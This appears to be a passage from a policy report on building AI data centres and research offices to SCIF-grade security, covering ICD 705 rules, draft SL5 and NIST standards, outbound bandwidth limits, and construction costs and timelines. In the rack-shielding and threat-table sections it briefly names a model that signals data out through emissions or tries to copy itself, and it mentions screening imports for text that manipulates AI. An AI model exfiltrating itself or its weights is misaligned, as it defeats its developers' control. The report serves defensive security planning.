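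RAND's own advice is a good reason to spend money elsewhere first. It generally advises companies to have mature versions of one level's measures in place before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. It also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defences against another.

The Harris and Harris report also includes another former OpenAI researcher's account of what such a gap might look like. He described one flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and a second that would have let any employee copy weights from the servers undetected. He said managers knew about both and left them unfixed for months. This is one person's account, but if it is right, stronger physical barriers would not have fixed either flaw.

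RAND's experts also disagreed about whether the highest levels are worth having. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. Both views count against SCIF-grade construction, since it would be either unnecessary or ineffective against those operations.

Proponents respond to the criticism that SCIF-grade protection is useless by setting a lower goal. Volkov and colleagues think delaying a leak is worthwhile even if nobody can prevent it forever. Harris and Harris want to make attacks on data centres difficult enough that investigators can trace them to a government, which would then have to fear retaliation. Their argument is stronger for sabotage than for theft, because the victim of a quiet theft may never know it happened.

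A company can fix a software flaw in days, but it can't quickly move a data hall away from a city street or add shielding to finished walls. RAND therefore makes an exception to its usual priorities for an organisation that needs to rise several security levels within a few years. It recommends that such an organisation identify the measures that take longest and start on those while it completes the basic ones.

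A company planning a new building can follow both positions. It can fix its software and reduce the number of people with access now, while choosing a site and layout that leave room for stronger protection. The case for putting ordinary security first is much stronger for a company with no building planned and known vulnerabilities in its network.

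## How would the rules have to change for an AI data centre?

Most of ICD 705's requirements for walls, doors and alarms could apply to a data hall unchanged. The rules are a poor fit for power and cooling openings, the constant replacement of broken hardware, and the network traffic inside the hall. A data hall also needs a limit on how fast data can leave, which may protect a very large file better than a thicker wall would.

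The rules were written mostly for offices. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec divides the compartmented areas inside a SCIF into three types. People read and work at computers in the first, hold discussions in the second, and store material such as notes, slides and removable drives in the third. None of these types resembles a hall where thousands of machines run with almost nobody present.

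### Power and cooling lines

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports estimates for several large AI sites. The Stargate site of OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts, and Project Rainier, an Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, draws about 751. One rack of AI chips uses between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. If all the power at Abilene went to racks of 100 kilowatts each, the site would have:

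295,000 kilowatts ÷ 100 kilowatts = 2,950 racks

The Tech Spec's preference for a single electrical entry point suits an office. Data centres usually have at least two separate power feeds, so that one fault doesn't stop the work. A single entry point would also give a saboteur one place to attack. Rules for data centres should probably allow two guarded entry points that are far apart.

Liquid cooling may make the rules on air ducts easier to meet. They require steel bars in ducts large enough for a person to crawl through. Water in pipes replaces some of the cooling air, so a hall full of the newest chips may need fewer ducts of that size. Metal pipes may still need the TEMPEST measures described earlier.

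Shared equipment is harder to deal with. Under the Tech Spec, pipes and cables that serve other areas may not pass through a SCIF unless the accrediting official approves extra protection. In a data centre, one cooling plant may serve several halls, so the company would have to give the secure hall its own plant or guard the shared one as closely as the hall itself.

A company also has to plan for chips that it can't yet buy. Help Net Security notes that older data centres can't run the densest racks without being rebuilt. The Tech Spec lets builders install spare conduits for later use if they fill them with soundproofing material and cap them. Larger spare openings for future cooling pipes would need a similar rule, because cutting through a finished wall would require more construction workers and possibly a new accreditation.

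### Hardware that breaks every day

Hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A single failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Somebody has to replace the broken part, and that person may work for the vendor.

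ICD 705 can treat building work as occasional. During a renovation, the Tech Spec requires barriers that stop workers from reaching or seeing the SCIF's normal operations. A technician can't stay behind a barrier while replacing a chip in a working rack.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* uses escorts instead. Anyone without the company's highest level of vetting, including a vendor's technician, needs a continuous escort who has it, and the company must log everything the visitor does. Two people with that vetting must be present at all times. Suppose vendors make 24 one-hour repairs a day, one after another, and two vetted employees attend each:

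24 repairs × 1 hour × 2 employees = 48 hours of staff time a day

Six people on eight-hour shifts would do nothing but watch repairs. At a larger site, several repairs would overlap, and the number would grow.

Better software can reduce the number of repair visits. Guo and Tomlinson describe methods that recompute only the part of a training step that a failure destroyed, while the other machines keep running. A company that uses these methods could leave broken parts in place and have its own vetted staff replace them in one weekly round.

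Each repair also brings a new part in and takes an old one out. A drive that has held a checkpoint should never go back to the vendor, even if it no longer works, because a specialist may be able to read it. The company would need a place inside the perimeter to destroy such parts. For new hardware, the SL5 Standard requires physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Rules for a data hall should therefore require a secure inspection room near the loading dock, which an ordinary SCIF has little need for.

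### Traffic inside the hall

The chips in a training cluster exchange data so quickly that a copy of the weights could pass unnoticed. A comparison in VentureBeat gives the combined speed of the links between chips in one Nvidia Rubin rack as 260 terabytes per second, twice that of the previous generation. At that speed, the one-terabyte model used as an example earlier would need about four thousandths of a second:

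1 terabyte ÷ 260 terabytes per second ≈ 0.004 seconds

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. Those standards are mostly written for networks where defenders can watch traffic as it enters and leaves, or inspect it at checkpoints between parts of the network. In a training cluster, most traffic stays inside, where it moves too fast for many monitoring tools and often passes through no point where it could be inspected.

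The foundation found two other gaps that a wall doesn't close, in the protection of checkpoints (portable copies of the model) and of the management network. This network connects to a small separate processor in each server, which lets administrators remotely restart the server, change its settings and install low-level software. An attacker who controls the network could reach much of the cluster without entering the hall. The foundation recommends isolating it and giving it the strictest protection.

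It also found that ordinary data centre standards rarely do enough about stray signals, except in classified environments. This is one gap that ICD 705 can help fill, but data centre operators need other rules for traffic, checkpoints and remote management.

### Red Zones and Weight Enclaves

Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in March 2026, combines a building based on ICD 705 with a new network design. It is mainly meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. The design therefore covers training and internal use, and has no service open to the public.

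The outer layer is the Red Zone. Every system with a network path to protected information must be in one, including a researcher's computer in a remote office if it can query the model at all. A Black Zone has no such path, though it can be in the same building. In TEMPEST, encryption turns a red line black, but under the Standard, a room whose only link to the protected network is encrypted is still Red.

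In some respects, a Red Zone is stricter than a SCIF. The Standard bans windows unless safety codes require them, while the Tech Spec only advises against them. The Standard also requires radio shielding in every Red Zone instead of leaving the decision to a TEMPEST specialist. It requires soundproofing even in data halls, though it could adopt the Tech Spec's exception for storage areas where no discussions take place.

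People enter and leave through a vestibule with sensors and two interlocking doors, where a system checks more than one credential. The second door stays shut until the system has identified the person, so a stranger can't slip in behind an employee. The Tech Spec also recommends vestibules where practical, but mainly to block sound and the view through the door. A data hall would need at least one vestibule large enough for a rack and the people moving it.

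The Weight Enclaves are isolated networks inside the protected network that hold all systems that read the weights directly. Training, answering requests and studying the model's inner workings all happen there. Systems in the enclaves run only code that the company has tested and signed. Other systems can send requests through a controlled connection but can't read the weights.

The paper leaves open whether an enclave needs a separate rack, room or building. This matters to a company planning construction because a locked rack could go into an existing hall, while a separate building would need its own site, power and cooling.

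### Shielded racks and protected chips

The SL5 Standard requires shielded racks for enclave systems that process protected models, in addition to the shielding around the Red Zone. The racks must reduce signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The purposes of this requirement include stopping a foreign intelligence service from reading the signals and stopping an AI model from deliberately varying them to send messages out.

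Each rack still needs power, optical fibres and, above 100 kilowatts, pipes for liquid cooling. The openings for these must preserve the shielding, and so must the door that technicians open for repairs, of which there would be almost 3,000, one per rack. The Standard lists the required strength of the shielding as an open question and mentions a reduced specification as one option. In the published experiments described earlier, attackers recovered weights only from small models and with a probe right beside the chip. It would therefore be reasonable to keep the full specification for equipment that handles encryption keys and use the reduced one elsewhere until there is better evidence.

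The Standard also uses the chips as a barrier. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them internally and block the rest of the server from reading its memory. It would encrypt data sent to other chips, and might erase its secrets if it detected tampering. The nearest equivalent in an office SCIF is the approved safe, which protects its contents from someone already in the room. A chip like this could give a running model some of the protection that closed storage gives to papers.

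Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. According to the Standard, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, and vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they design for. New security features take years to develop, so a company has to agree on them with the vendor before the design is final. Until such chips arrive, the data centre has to rely more on walls, guards and escorts.

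### Cables between buildings and sites

Data that leaves a Red Zone needs protection in transit. For traffic from a Weight Enclave, the SL5 Standard requires a protected distribution system (hardened pipes and alarms around the cables) even if the traffic is encrypted. A normal SCIF needs one only for unencrypted traffic. The pipe makes the cables harder to tap, which matters if an attacker can break the encryption.

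An alarmed pipe works between buildings on one campus, but nobody could guard one across several states. The Standard is unclear about whether long-distance links need such a pipe. Its overview describes these systems as meant for nearby connections, but the detailed requirement covers all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone.

For links between sites, the Standard requires two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw or back door in one would leave the other intact. Both need validation at Level 3 or higher under FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for encryption equipment. The National Security Agency certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them. The Standard leaves open whether the commercial devices are good enough, and whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the strongest states.

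### Which parts of ICD 705 apply to which threat?

The SL5 Standard calls for an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. The choice depends on whether a company is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, stolen research and AI models that act against their developer. However, the Standard never lists the two subsets, so a builder can't use it to decide which requirements to leave out. The threats and the rules themselves suggest this division:

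| Threat | Most useful parts of ICD 705 | What a company would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and keys | Walls, alarms, access control, bans on portable drives, cable records, shielding for key equipment | A limit on outbound data, protected chips |
| Theft of research ideas | Soundproofing, screened windows, bans on phones and recorders, mainly in offices | Protection against deliberate listening, rules for work outside the building |
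| Sabotage | Access control, monitoring of construction workers | Guards for power and cooling equipment, checks on training data and software |
| A model that tries to copy itself | Bans on wireless devices, cable records, shielding | Controls on the code it can run and the data it can send |

The Standard's authors accept that its top level may require an updated ICD 705, with supplements for AI data centres and AI researchers' offices.

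Several of the Standard's open questions directly affect the building. They include the strength of the racks, the separation of the enclaves, how to classify Red Zones for TEMPEST purposes, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. The Standard also leaves open the value of self-certification. A company that built to version 0.1 today would have to guess the answers, and some wrong guesses would be expensive to correct.

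### How slow must the outbound connection be?

The SL5 Standard's most useful addition to SCIF practice is probably a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit works even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. The Standard leaves each company to set the figure according to the size of its model and the attacker it expects.

Suppose a company wants the theft of the same one-terabyte model to take at least a year, or 31,536,000 seconds:

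8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second

Total outbound traffic must therefore stay near 0.25 megabits per second, about 4,000 times slower than a one-gigabit line. This is close to RAND's 2024 proposal for SL5, which allowed 50 gigabytes a month, an average of about 0.15 megabits per second.

For text, 0.25 megabits per second is still a lot. It carries about 32,000 characters every second, more than enough for a team of researchers reading answers. It would not support a popular public service. If each user receives 50 tokens a second and each token takes four characters, the connection can serve about 160 people at once:

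32,000 characters per second ÷ (50 tokens × 4 characters) = 160 users

The Standard suggests that a company could save capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, sending summaries instead of raw results, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

The speed limit has to cover every route out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) discusses using network taps to check whether a data centre complies with an international agreement. Such taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. A speed limit has the same weakness, which is another reason to keep ICD 705's rules on cables.

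Keeping copies at several sites weakens the limit too. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own limit of 0.25 megabits per second, an attacker inside all ten could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in about five weeks instead of a year. A company should set one limit for each model and divide it among the enclaves that hold a copy.

### What compression does to the limit

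A thief doesn't have to take the file in the form in which the company stores it. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI chips have moved from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit formats. The comparison in VentureBeat already gives the chips' speed in a 4-bit format. With control of a machine inside the enclave, a thief could round the weights to fewer bits before sending them. For a model with one trillion parameters, the approximate figures are:

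| Bits per parameter | File size | Limit that makes theft take a year | Time to steal it at 0.25 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 0.51 megabits per second | 2 years |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 0.25 megabits per second | 1 year |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 0.13 megabits per second | 6 months |
| 2 | 0.25 terabytes | 0.06 megabits per second | 3 months |

Rounding the weights usually makes a model somewhat worse, and a two-bit copy might be much worse, but a thief may accept some loss of quality. The company should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, which it can find by compressing its own model to different sizes and testing each version.

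The SL5 Standard assumes that a protected model is much larger than the outputs the company needs to send, and calls for other controls where this isn't true. Small secrets are the obvious problem, as they are with stray signals. At 0.25 megabits per second, the 100 million additional parameters in the earlier example would take under an hour to send out, and an encryption key would take about a thousandth of a second.

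### Training across several sites

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility, and the SL5 Standard prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. These rules conflict with how some companies now build data centres. Guo and Tomlinson explain that training across several data centres gets around the limits on power, space and cooling at any one site. Microsoft, for example, connects sites with dedicated optical fibre so they can train a model together almost in real time.

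The speed limit would make such training impossible. During training, the chips repeatedly exchange gradients, the adjustments to each parameter. If gradients and weights both take one byte per parameter, a full set of gradients is as large as the model. A connection slow enough to make theft take a year would therefore also take a year to exchange one set. To exchange one set a day, the sites would need about 93 megabits per second, and at that speed a thief could take the model in a day. Compressing the gradients would help, but a thief could also compress the weights.

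For larger transfers, the Standard requires encrypted physical media, which in practice means sending a drive by courier. As a speculative example, it suggests that each site could run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and exchange results by drive once a day.

A courier carrying a one-terabyte drive on a six-hour journey moves data at an average of about 370 megabits per second, nearly 1,500 times the outbound limit, so the procedure for these drives needs as much care as the network. ICD 705 restricts portable storage, so a data-centre version would need a narrow exception for them. The Standard requires two people to approve sensitive operations on weights, at least one of them with the highest level of vetting, but does not specify how the drive should travel. It would be sensible to send the encryption key separately and to destroy or erase the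 drive at its destination.

The company could avoid these transfers by keeping all its training at one site, but that would give an attacker a single target. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, while debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and that the attacks caused regional outages. A SCIF's walls are meant to stop burglars and eavesdroppers, and ICD 705's deadlines for guards to respond are little help against a drone.

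### RAND's data centre for finished models

Two publications from the summer of 2026 take different approaches from the SL5 Standard:

| Design | Main use | Connection to the outside | What it shares with SCIF practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard, March 2026 | Training and internal research | None, apart from encrypted links between the company's own sites | Most of the building rules, with extra shielding and stricter entry |
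| RAND's inference data centre, August 2026 | Running finished models for sensitive purposes | Very limited, through one-way links | Restricted entry and strict separation of systems |
| NIST draft, July 2026 | Training models and serving customers | Normally open to outside users through a controlled gateway | Very little, because the building is outside its scope |

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building for inference, which means running a model after its training is complete. The building is intended to meet SL5 from the start. Because the model no longer changes, the designers can remove many functions that a training site needs, which leaves less for an attacker to target.

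The main methods RAND combines include partitioning and data diodes. Partitioning divides the system so that an attacker who takes over one part doesn't automatically control the others. A data diode passes data in only one direction. An optical version can have a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. A diode that brings questions in can't carry weights out, but the data centre still has to return answers, so the outbound route needs its own checks and probably a limit on how fast data can leave.

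The third method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design always follows its specification. RAND applies it to the rules for passing data between the separate parts and to other critical components. Unlike ordinary testing, a proof can cover every possible input. But it can't catch mistakes in the specification or show that a factory built the chip as designed. The data centre would still need walls and hardware inspections.

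A presentation from March by Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describes what is probably an earlier stage of this work, since Comer works at RAND and the constraints are very similar. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed each step in running a data centre, and removed every step and feature they could do without. They then defined what the remaining parts must and must not do, and repeated the process. This led to five decisions:

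- The service may run intermittently and return answers late.
- The software stays fixed, and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-built for this one purpose.
- Only a restricted set of physical supplies may enter.
- As few people as possible work on site.

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits. If they are right, building SCIF walls around an existing commercial hall would achieve less than one would expect for the cost. Their design also avoids some problems with repairs and visitors, though a site with few staff must tolerate broken machines or shut down for maintenance.

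RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends data centres of this kind for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its model every few weeks and serves millions of people would find them very hard to use.

RAND also states that such centres can be built now with proven technologies. That is more optimistic than its 2024 report, which relied on a new kind of hardware module for serving a model at SL5. But RAND recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so the claim applies to the individual components. Nobody can know how well the components work together until someone has built a prototype and a skilled team has tried to break into it.

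### The NIST draft

The Guo and Tomlinson draft, NIST Special Publication 800-239, responds to the White House AI Action Plan's call for new standards. NIST's computer security staff wrote it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft starts from supercomputers rather than SCIFs, and divides an AI data centre into four zones:

- The computing zone trains and runs models.
- The storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and other files.
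- The access zone connects users and outside data to the system.
- The management zone configures and monitors everything else.

The four NIST zones group systems by what they do, while a Red Zone is a walled physical area that could include all four. A company could use the NIST zones to decide which systems need to communicate, then put those with direct access to weights in a more protected room.

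The draft covers a much more open data centre than the SL5 Standard does. Several customers may share the same machines, and the access zone answers requests from outside. Customers, model owners and the data centre's operator must each protect themselves from the others. ICD 705's co-use agreements between agencies don't cover this. A cloud provider that runs another company's model would need rules for who may enter, who keeps the keys and who can shut the system down.

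Like the SL5 Standard, the NIST draft includes limits on the speed of a data centre's incoming and outgoing connections, but it treats them as an option for some high-security data centres and gives no figure. It recommends detailed logs, hardware that checks its own software at startup, encryption of data during processing, and human approval for critical actions.

The draft's public comment period ended on 25 September 2026. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) points out that earlier NIST publications have become requirements in government contracts, and that the final version of this one could too.

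The draft excludes the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff, which raise the hardest questions about ICD 705. A related NIST effort will cover these areas and could adapt ICD 705 for data centres. For now, a company building a data centre has to choose between ICD 705, which was written for rooms where people work, and a first draft with open questions about the racks.

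## What would SCIF-grade construction cost, and how long would it take?

An office that meets SCIF standards costs roughly two to three times as much as an ordinary one. For an AI data hall, the same measures probably add only a few percent to the total, because the chips cost far more than the building. Delay is the bigger problem, since leaving a hall full of chips idle for two months can cost more than the security measures.

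### What the government pays

The clearest recent price is for an office building at Fort Meade, Maryland. The National Security Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) prices the 760,000-square-foot building, built entirely to SCIF standards, at $751 per square foot. Parking, utilities, supervision and other items bring the request to $885 million, or about $1,160 per square foot of the building. Another $193.5 million for furniture, security, computer and audiovisual equipment comes from other budgets.

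The same document contains a $500 million request to buy a campus in San Antonio that the agency already leases and that includes a data centre. That works out at about $525 per square foot, but the price also covers offices, a warehouse and 100 acres of land, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a secure data hall.

Neither figure shows what the buildings would have cost without the SCIF requirements. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) does estimate this premium. The guidance expired in 2014, so its dollar figures are out of date, but its method is still useful. It starts with the price of an ordinary office and adds a percentage for each feature, with security labour, such as the staff who watch the building site, as a separate item. For a site in the United States with a low or medium technical threat, the percentages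 are:

| Feature | Added construction cost | Added security labour |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 square feet | 60% | 40% |
| 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 40% | 30% |
| Over 50,000 square feet | 30% | 20% |
| Watching the construction site | None | 50% |
| Soundproofing without radio shielding | 30% | 10% |
| Radio shielding | 100% | 20% |
| Labour supply | 10% | None |

A planner picks one of the three sizes and one of the two shielding options, then adds the other rows. In the Corps's example, 7,500 square feet of ordinary office space costs $252 per square foot. Making it a SCIF without shielding adds $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security labour, which brings the total to 2.7 times the ordinary price.

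Industry figures are lower or similar. *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, an article in the trade magazine Area Development, gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the consultancy Plante Moran, puts larger SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. Some of these prices may cover only fitting out an existing building.

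Small SCIFs cost more per square foot because some costs are fixed. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a builder, says a tiny SCIF needs the same kind of door, alarm system and construction oversight as a huge one. Adamo Security's *Top factors and applications that increase the price of building a SCIF* says halving the size of a 600-square-foot SCIF doesn't halve its price.

A company also has to check what a quoted price includes. The *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) includes the conduits and trays for an alarm system in the price of an ordinary building, but not the installation of the alarms. It also leaves out cybersecurity, design, supervision and the wiring for electronic security.

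### An office for 200 researchers

The first estimate needs a floor area. GovCon Wire's *USACE Baltimore District Seeks Comments on PLA for $500M CNMF MOF Building* describes a planned military cyber headquarters, also at Fort Meade, with 750,894 square feet for 2,437 people. That is about 308 square feet per person, including meeting rooms and corridors:

200 people × 308 square feet = 61,600 square feet

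The estimate assumes an ordinary office costs $400 per square foot to build, a round figure for illustration. The second and third columns below apply the Corps's percentages. The first column uses the same construction costs but much cheaper security labour, based on the National Security Agency's budget, which sets aside $10 million, or about $13 per square foot, for clearances and the time workers lose to escorts.

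| Cost per square foot | No shielding, cheap security labour | No shielding | With shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Extra construction | $280 | $280 | $560 |
| Security labour | $13 | $320 | $360 |
| Total | $693 | $1,000 | $1,320 |
| Premium over an ordinary office | 73% | 150% | 230% |
| Whole office | $43 million | $62 million | $81 million |

An ordinary office of the same size would cost about $25 million. The construction costs look plausible because the agency's figure of $751 per square foot falls between $680 for an unshielded office and $960 for a shielded one.

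The cost of security labour is much less certain. The agency may pay less because it already guards the building site, or it may pay for some of the work from other budgets. A company that certifies its own building could also decide how closely to watch the workers. That choice alone changes the price of the unshielded office by almost $19 million.

Guards are a running cost. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five employees to cover shifts, holidays and sickness. At an assumed $150,000 a year per employee, each post would cost $750,000 a year, so two posts would cost $15 million over ten years.

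Early estimates for large secure buildings can also be far too low. GovCon Wire described the cyber headquarters as a $500 million project. *FY 2027 Budget Estimates Military Construction, Defense-Wide*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), requests authority to spend $1.34 billion for Cyber Command, and a department funding table spreads the same sum for this building over four years. The $500 million and $1.34 billion figures may not cover the same work. For example, a copy of the solicitation on FedOps also includes 1,758 parking spaces.

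### A data hall with 1,000 racks

The second estimate is for a hall with 100 megawatts of AI chips, about a third of the power that the Stargate site in Abilene draws. At 100 kilowatts each, that makes 1,000 racks. The estimate allows 100 square feet per rack, which leaves room for aisles, electrical rooms, a loading dock and a room for inspecting new hardware. The prices of chips, ordinary data-centre construction and shielded racks are assumptions:

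| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in their racks | 1,000 racks × $3 million | $3 billion |
| Ordinary building with power and cooling | 100 megawatts × $12 million | $1.2 billion |
| Extra cost of a shielded SCIF-grade building | 100,000 square feet × $920 | $92 million |
| Extra cost of shielded racks | 1,000 racks × $100,000 | $100 million |

The $920 premium is the same as for the shielded office. On these assumptions, an ordinary data hall costs $12,000 per square foot, so the stronger building adds a little under 8 percent to the price of construction and 2.2 percent to the combined price of the building and the chips. The shielded racks bring the total premium to 4.6 percent.

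The calculation does not apply the Corps's percentages to the whole $12,000 because most of the price of a data hall is for transformers, generators and cooling machinery, which thicker walls don't make more expensive. However, a data hall's power and cooling lines need far more filters and shielded openings than an office's do, so $920 may be too low. If the true figure were three times as high, the building and the racks would together add 9 percent.

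The result also depends on how much power each rack draws. At 30 kilowatts per rack, at the low end of the range reported earlier, the same 100 megawatts would need more than three times the floor area. The premium for the building would rise to about $307 million, or 7 percent of the cost of the hall and its chips.

Electricity gives another comparison. At an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, the chips alone would use:

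100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.06 = about $53 million a year

The stronger building therefore costs less than two years of electricity. Ten guard posts would add $7.5 million a year, and vetted staff to escort repair technicians would be a further annual cost. A small company would struggle to pay for either the building or the guards, but neither cost is a good reason for a company that can afford the chips to reject SCIF-grade walls.

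### Is it cheaper to convert an existing building?

Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a builder, considers fitting out an existing building typically the cheapest way to create a SCIF. Stolley and colleagues, who are lawyers, warn that retrofitting may cost more than a complete rebuild, but they are mainly concerned with adding radio shielding to finished SCIFs, which means opening up their walls and ceilings.

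For an AI company, converting an empty office floor into a secure workspace may well be the cheapest option, but converting a working data hall is much harder. Stolley and colleagues expect tenants to need temporary space during a renovation because builders can't renovate a SCIF while people are using it. A company can't easily move 1,000 racks there.

The cost of stopping work can exceed the cost of building. If $3 billion of chips stay useful for five years, each idle month wastes:

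$3 billion ÷ 60 months = $50 million

A two-month shutdown therefore costs $100 million, more than the $92 million premium for building the hall to SCIF standards from the start. The company could reduce the shutdown cost by renovating one part of the hall at a time, if the other parts can run without it.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It reaches the same conclusion about security features in general, that they are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and notes that some may be impossible to add later.

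### How long it takes

The National Security Agency's building should take almost seven years to design and build. Design ran from December 2021 to March 2024, and construction should run from July 2024 to November 2028. A private company that already has the money could probably build much faster, since the agency's project is more than twelve times the size of the 200-person office and depends on yearly budgets.

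Accreditation can take as long as a company might hope construction would take. Stolley and colleagues estimate 12 to 18 months, and possibly longer if the 2025 revision increases demand. This is a law firm's estimate, not an official one. The Navy's NAVFAC (2022) requires accreditation before or at the same time as the builder hands over the facility, but gives no duration. Much of the accreditation work can therefore overlap with construction if the accrediting official is involved early.

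Shortages of eligible contractors and specialised parts can cause further delays. Plante Moran reports that the citizenship and clearance rules for builders limit the choice of contractors. Stolley and colleagues expect delays in getting parts such as vault doors, special seals and foil barriers, and higher prices for labour and materials.

AI companies would compete for these crews and parts with defence contractors, who generally have four to five years to meet the revised rules, according to Area Development. The related planning requirement has reportedly been withdrawn, which may have eased the pressure.

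IAPS describes AI data centres as going up at an unprecedented rate, so even a moderate delay matters. Suppose an ordinary hall takes two years from the first drawings to the first training run, and that SCIF-grade construction adds six months. A company that starts in October 2026 would then finish at these times:

| Type of hall | Total time | Ready for use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 months | October 2028 |
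| SCIF-grade, certified by the company during construction | 30 months | April 2029 |
| Accredited, with approval after construction | 42 to 48 months | April to October 2030 |

If the company left the chips idle while it waited 12 to 18 months for accreditation, it would waste $600 million to $900 million. It would more likely order them later and fall behind its competitors. The delay is a much stronger argument against seeking accreditation than the cost of construction, and it applies even if the company could find a government sponsor.

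### Should a company build before the rules are settled?

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists facility construction among the requirements companies must plan years ahead if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force's six-month target for switching to SL5 is only realistic if the building already exists. On the timetable above, a company that waited until 2028 to start would miss the target even if it self-certified the building.

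A company that starts now risks building to requirements that later change. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) is based on version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec, and any newer version will override it. The SL5 Standard is still a first draft. A company could pay for shielding that the final rules don't require, or install the wrong kind.

Some decisions must be made early, whatever the final rules require. The choice of site determines the distance to the fence, who the neighbours are, and how long guards will take to arrive. The layout determines whether one secure hall can have its own power and cooling, and where pipes and cables will pass through the walls. Alarm equipment, card readers and locks can come later, as long as the builders leave room for them.

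Shielding is a closer decision, and the figures above give a rough way to make it. Under the Corps's percentages, shielding the hall during construction adds $320 per square foot, or $32 million. Suppose adding it later costs the same but also shuts down the hall for two months. The later job would then cost $132 million:

$32 million ÷ $132 million = 24%

Shielding the hall from the start is therefore worthwhile if the company sees at least a one-in-four chance of needing shielding later. The published experiments on stray signals hardly justify that expectation on their own, but a likely government contract or a law requiring SL5 could. Waiting makes more sense for the research office, because having two hundred people work elsewhere for a few months would cost much less than $100 million, provided the first builders leave enough space in the walls for the foil.

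## What would working inside a SCIF do to AI research?

Working inside a SCIF would probably slow AI research, but no published study seems to measure by how much. The air gap (no connection to outside networks) and vetting, which AI proposals add to ICD 705, would cause the longest delays, and the room itself would cause shorter ones.

### A working day

A researcher in an office built to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would leave her phone and smartwatch in a locker and pass through a vestibule that checks her badge and fingerprint. Guards might search her bag. If she were the first to arrive on a Saturday, she would have to wait, because the Standard requires two people with the highest level of vetting to be present.

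A researcher's computer inside the SCIF can reach the company's models but not the internet, and she can't check on a training run from home. If she needs a new software library, somebody has to bring a copy in through a staging area. Software there scans it for malicious content, including text written to manipulate an AI model, and people review what the scan flags. Results also need to be checked before they leave the building.

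A visiting professor would have to show government identification and sign a log that records their citizenship and reason for visiting. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec, an escort watches an uncleared visitor throughout the visit, and a light or sign warns staff that the visitor is there. Most teams would probably meet the professor outside the SCIF instead.

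These burdens have different origins:

| Burden | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| No personal phones | ICD 705 |
| Visitor logs, escorts and possible searches | ICD 705 |
| Control of drives entering and leaving | ICD 705, which refers to a separate directive on computer security |
| No work from home | Both ICD 705 and the SL5 Standard |
| No internet on the protected network | The air gap |
| Screening of all incoming data | The SL5 Standard |
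| Background checks, travel reports and the two-person rule | The SL5 Standard's vetting and access rules |

A company that copied only the SCIF building rules could keep internet access. A SCIF may also hold unclassified computers, so the company could put an online computer near the protected one if it guarded the online computer against tampering. A researcher could then read documentation online and retype a few lines on the protected computer.

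The lockers and doors cost relatively little time. If each passage takes five minutes and a researcher makes four a day, she loses 20 minutes, or about 4 percent of an eight-hour day. Waiting for imports could cost much more. Suppose an experiment takes two days, an import adds a third, and she has nothing else to do while she waits:

| Experiments that need an import | Experiments in 100 working days | Loss |
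|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | None |
| One in five | 45 | 9% |
| Half | 40 | 20% |
| All | 33 | 33% |

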